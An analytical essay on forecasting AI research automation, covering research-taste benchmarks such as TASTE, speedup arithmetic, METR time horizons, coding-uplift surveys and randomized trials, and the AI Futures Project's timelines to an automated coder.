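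Models do much worse when they have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 135 proposals for AI safety research, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence.

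Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, scored the same proposal higher as that person did in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%, give or take about 10 points. No other model did clearly better than guessing, although some were among the best on general tests of agents.

The human standard of 77% is weaker than it looks. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that people could revise their judgments after talking to someone, but the models could not. According to the reply, this is true, but varying how long the models reason is a more principled way to test them. Fable 5 improved from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60%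 at the highest.

The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model that disagreed with the researchers and was right would lose marks.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, which the instructions told them not to do. This is a narrower problem than poor taste. Fable 5 was right in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. On those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

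### How models can pass one test and fail the other

TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. Different models did best on them, but that doesn't explain the difference in results, because Opus 5 was about as efficient as the experts on the four TasteVal tasks mentioned above and near chance on TASTE. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score after every experiment, so a poor guess uses an hour or two of chip time and the model can learn from it. In TASTE, the model has to commit to a judgment before there are any results to learn from.

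Coming up with ideas may be less of a problem than knowing which ones are good. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark in which agents read a paper and choose what to test next, cites blind comparisons in which expert researchers rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. It also cites evidence that agents' ideas stay close to the papers they start from, so the novelty may be superficial.

Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers fits the same pattern. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) describes agents that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified each failure and could measure it. Deciding which failures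 will matter in future models, and how to detect them, is closer to what TASTE measures.

There is weaker evidence about decisions within real projects. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next steps that AI and human researchers proposed in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These results would put the models at or slightly above the researchers' level, but the strength of this evidence depends on who judged the steps and how Anthropic picked the sessions.

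Evaluators have begun to test for more than the ability to complete long tasks. When METR (2026) assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, its five tests included one on conceptual arguments as well as a contest to train a small language model quickly.

### What researchers would count as automation

In interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in 2025, 15 of the 25 AI researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has to discard the bad ones. A PhD student said this might be hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

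Participants proposed very different signs that automation was near:

| Participant | What would count as a milestone |
|---|---|
| Professor | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct, and could therefore rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library |
| Researcher at a nonprofit | AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters by itself, even if it can't do so reliably |
| PhD student | AI proposes a new approach to post-training (the stages after pretraining) and confirms that it works on models of about 30 billion parameters |
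| Researcher at a large technology company | Models get better at evaluating research ideas, including in areas whose papers they haven't trained on |

Agents came close to the professor's milestone within months. Carlini's compiler had ten times as many lines, though not all were correct, and Anthropic still needed its researchers. The PhD student's milestone is more demanding because it requires both a good idea and an expensive test of it. The student thought comparable advances in pretraining would come within one or two years. One of the ten thousand agents' labs reported a 30% saving in compute, which would be such an advance if other labs confirmed it. Models have made the least visible progress on the last milestone, judging by TASTE.

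Participants also mentioned limits that better judgment can ease but not remove. In 11 of the interviews, computing power came up as a possible constraint on automated research.

### How the remaining work limits the speed

If AI makes a share s of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged, a project takes 1 − s of its former time. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating half the work of research doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast, so most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last tenth. These percentages have to be shares of time, not of tasks. If an AI does nine tasks out of ten but the tenth takes half the time, research is only twice as fast.

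In the data-ordering project, 560 of the 1,000 hours of labour go on programming, running experiments and evaluating models. Another 160 go on scoring the documents, which is data work that may or may not be easy to check. The other 280 go on deciding what to compare, finding out why the gain disappeared, and judging the results. Suppose the team also spends 500 hours waiting for computers and does nothing else in that time.

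| What AI does instantly | Hours left, including waiting | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 | 1 |
| Programming, running and evaluating | 940 | 1.6 |
| The same, and scoring the documents | 780 | 1.9 |
| All of the labour | 500 | 3.0 |
| All of the labour, with experiments chosen 2.3 times as efficiently | 217 | 6.9 |

In this example, AI that replaces every person but runs the same experiments they did only triples the speed. Choosing experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal more than doubles that speed. This assumes the multiplier carries over to larger and messier projects, where the score is less clear and each run costs more.

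The formula can also understate the effect of fast engineering, because it holds the rest of the project fixed. An AI that is only good at easily checked programming could still write code that makes every experiment run twice as fast. The waiting time in the third row would then fall from 500 hours to 250, and the project would go 2.8 times as fast as it would without AI, instead of 1.9 times. A team that needed almost no time or money for engineering would also choose its projects differently, perhaps replacing one large experiment with hundreds of small ones.

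Greenblatt answers his own doubts about taste in a similar way. As he understands it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas, so very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed up progress a great deal. He thinks AI might resemble such engineers once its judgment improves moderately. He also imagines an AI that does every easily checked task a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is otherwise no better than the models of early 2026. He expects that even this AI would accelerate research massively, probably by some route that nobody uses today.

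This reply is persuasive about speed. Greenblatt's fast engineers could run large parts of a project for months, but they would still rely on people for ideas and some of the taste. If a company dismissed those people and its AI then needed even a quarter more experiments to reach the same results, research limited mainly by computing power would slow by about a fifth. Full automation allows a slowdown of only 5%.

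## Measuring automation by speed-up instead of task length

There may be no horizon that marks the point when AI research is automated, or no way to find it, though forecasters who argue over whether it is one year or 125 years all assume that it exists. The first problem is that there are two ways to define a horizon when AI is measured against people.

If an AI's horizon is the longest task at which it still does as well as people, then an AI that matches people at every task length has an infinite horizon, and any finite threshold corresponds to an AI that does worse than people at some lengths. On METR's definition, human level would be a finite horizon because people also fail at long tasks, but nobody knows how long that horizon is.

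Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so METR's method would rate the proof as a seven-year task. But generations of skilled mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the theorem, so a mathematician can't normally complete such a task in seven years. An AI that completed half of such tasks would be far better at them than people are.

The unknown threshold could therefore be quite short. Suppose the best people complete one in twenty of the tasks that take a successful person ten years. An AI that does exactly as well has odds of 1 to 19 at that length. With Claude Mythos Preview's slope (a β of about 0.80), its 50% horizon would be

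$$\frac{10\ \text{years}}{19^{1/0.80}} \approx 0.25\ \text{years}$$

or about three months. If people complete one in five of those tasks, the answer is 1.8 years. Nobody has measured how often people succeed at such lengths.

The infinite definition adds a requirement for automation, so someone who thought a one-month horizon was enough now has to wait for a longer one. Lifland argues that growth must speed up to reach infinity, but this alone is not a reason to expect automation sooner. An earlier date needs a separate reason to expect faster doublings, such as his claim about skills.

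The dilemma is milder for the automated coder than for full research automation. No company has coding tasks that would take one person a century, so an AI could replace the engineers long before its time horizon became infinite.

### What a doubled horizon leaves for people to do

In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns against speculating at all about horizons of months or years. One reason is that long human tasks mostly involve other people. Another is that METR draws its tasks from a population that nobody has defined very precisely, and Kwa thinks different reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

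He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A better AI may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and helping it will take longer each time. Suppose a researcher steps in ten times a week, for half an hour each time. If the next model needs help five times a week, for 50 minutes each time, the researcher's weekly time spent helping falls by only 17%, from 5 hours to 4 hours 10 minutes.

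To convert a horizon into a speed-up, Kwa would want to know how people spend their time when an AI with a horizon of Y hours helps them with a task of X hours. Someone would have to record the time spent writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. Suppose a task that takes ten hours without AI now takes 20 minutes of prompting, 40 minutes of waiting, two hours of checking and an hour of fixing the code by hand. The total is four hours, so the speed-up is 2.5x. If the researcher does other useful work during the wait, the speed-up is 3x.

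These data would have to come from sources such as screen recordings or code editor logs, and the relation would have to hold across many values of X and Y. But anyone with such records could calculate the present speed-up without using a horizon.

### Coding uplift as a yardstick

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its forecast mainly on coding uplift at the leading companies, because it is unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the automated coder. The forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

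Daniel Kokotajlo's simple version needs three numbers. He put present uplift at 2, assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and took 20 as the uplift that marks an automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.2\ \text{doublings}, \qquad 4.2 \times 5 \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

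The choice of threshold matters much less here than it did for horizons. The project's full model has a median of 32, which Kokotajlo lowered because the model leaves out that companies can use AI for coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. Using 32 would delay the date by less than four months. But 32 follows from the model's assumptions about how automation proceeds, and nobody has observed a company with an uplift of 20 or 32 that could do without its engineers.

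The doubling time has a weaker basis. Kokotajlo began with surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend, and then to five months out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

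The early surveys strongly affect this rate because the calculation divides by a very small gain. If the true starting figure had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain would have doubled every 2.7 months. The two surveys also differ in what they report. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff matters little unless it is getting worse. This is right if people always overstate the gain by the same proportion. But if they overstate the whole uplift by a quarter, 1.25 was really 1, so the gain started from zero and has no doubling time.

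### Revenue, and a model with no horizon

The project's other new method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

Companies publish revenue figures more readily than data on their engineers, but revenue depends on many things besides coding ability. The method leaves out profit margins, for example, and the share of a company's chips that serves customers. The forecasters used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year and expected it to slow soon. If revenue grows sixfold a year, overestimating the required revenue tenfold makes the forecast date 15 months too late.

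The trend also depends on which companies it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the combined growth of leading companies other than Google at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total.

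In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo, who says he chose the inputs without working out the results, took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is only modest support, because all three methods rely on the same model of how fast AI improves. The forecasters also say they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it.

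Kwa's simpler model for METR, the source of the 2032 forecast, instead tracks f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that people work only on the rest. The share rises along an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \sigma\bigl(v\,(\ln E - \ln E_{\text{half}})\bigr)$$

E is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how steeply the curve rises. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. Kwa assumes effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

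The steepness v thus determines how much better AI has to become, much as a horizon threshold does elsewhere. One way Kwa suggests estimating v is from horizons, perhaps corrected for the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Also, 99% automation is not the same as full research automation. Kwa deliberately assumed that AI never reaches 100% and that no amount of work on automated tasks can make up for missing work on the others. If a company in this model dismissed everyone who did the last 1%, its research would stop. The model also doesn't separate research taste from engineering, although AI has so far been much better at engineering.

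### Trials and surveys

In principle, measuring uplift only requires people to do the same kind of work with and without AI. METR (2026) tried this from August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. For each of more than 800 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
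|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, the ten developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed some of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Lowering pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to tell how long each task had taken.

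The bias is real, but its size is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and people using assumptions that deliberately favoured a high speed-up. These raised the estimated speed-up from 6% to about 20%, still far short of a doubling.

Anthropic's own staff gave a much higher figure. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a Slack poll of 130 people. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 compared with having no AI help. The 4 and the 1.2 don't directly contradict each other, because the staff had a newer, stronger model and did different work, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

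People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates were too favourable by 40 percentage points on average. AI also changes what people choose to do. A researcher may spend an hour with AI making an interactive chart that would have taken a day by hand. That looks like an eightfold speed-up, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the chart and lost very little.

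METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median estimates were that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even the lower figures may be inflated. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group.

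The survey's respondents also estimated that the value of their work with AI was 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain, meaning the excess over 1, doubled in about seven months over the first year, but the forecast implies a doubling time of more than 20 months over the second. Going from 2 times to 20 times would take two and a half years at the first rate and more than seven years at the second.

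A newer method doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because everyone does the same task, nobody can keep the tasks where AI helps most out of the study. But the speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6, not to working without AI, and it comes from one task on which progress is easy to measure.

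### From faster people to faster progress

Even a reliable uplift figure is ambiguous unless it is clear what was sped up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes making every employee four times faster at everything they do from having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Both differ from doing last week's tasks four times as fast. He guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its staff about 1.55 times faster at everything, and thought that well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the number was 4, he would expect an automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

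Progress speeds up by less than the staff do, because they also need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's rough rule for research on algorithms is

$$\text{speed of research} = (\text{labour uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

With labour four times as fast and no extra chips, research goes 2.15 times as fast. He attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't affect, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast.

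Greenblatt's rule requires a labour uplift of about 5 for progress to double. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40. Even if they all agreed on how large the uplift was, they would therefore still disagree widely about its effects.

Evaluators can also measure how fast AI models are improving, as METR did at Anthropic. METR found that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted is open to several interpretations.

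Cotra estimated that doubled progress implies a labour uplift of around 10. Her estimate is higher than Greenblatt's 5 partly because she allows for research getting harder as the easier discoveries are used up. It is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by then. If 12 were the true coding uplift, it would reach 20 in less than one more doubling, and Kokotajlo's simple method would put the automated coder in early 2027.

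### Whether uplift narrows the uncertainty

Kwa had hoped that even rough estimates of uplift would predict dates much more precisely than horizons do. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that there was too little evidence about present uplift or its trend to expect much tighter ranges. The table uses Kokotajlo's method to compare these two uncertainties, keeping his threshold of 20 and varying the other two numbers.

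| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings of the gain to reach 20 | Months at 3.5 per doubling | Months at 5 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's new developers) | 8.9 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2 (METR's returning developers) | 6.6 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.7 | 9 | 13 |

In the last column, the highest and lowest measurements are 31 months apart. Raising the horizon threshold from one year to 125 years would make the same difference if horizons doubled every 4.5 months. The comparison is a little unfair to uplift, because Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound and METR's trial used older models. Without that row, the range is still 20 months.

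Kwa's more promising idea was to check a forecast against how uplift has changed. Suppose AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and gave an uplift of 1.6 a year later, which in his model means it did 37.5% of the work. Horizons grew about eightfold over that year. If the share keeps rising along the same S-shaped curve, AI will do 95% of the work once its horizon reaches 14 years, so a threshold of 125 years looks too long. But the project's actual estimate of uplift was 1.8, which gives a horizon of only about one year, so a difference of 0.2 in the estimate changes the implied threshold by a factor of nearly 13.

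Horizons are easier to measure than uplift, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Anyone with the tasks and access to a model can rerun the test and get a similar answer, without estimating what people would have done without AI. This advantage is shrinking as models become able to complete most of the tasks, but uplift trials also get harder as AI improves. At an uplift of 20, a task that takes one day with AI takes 20 days without it. If the group without AI had 50 such tasks, the trial would need 1,000 days of work from people who would much prefer to use AI.

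One merit of forecasting speed-up is that events can soon contradict the forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply progress is 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of reaching that speed by November at under 4%. The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They don't know whether the model was wrong about the uplift or about the steps from uplift to progress.

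A company also can't tell from a speed-up alone how much it still needs its people. In the earlier example of research parity, the uplift was 4. It would still be 4 if AI alone became good enough for full automation while the combined speed stayed the same. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to find out how well its AI worked without human help.
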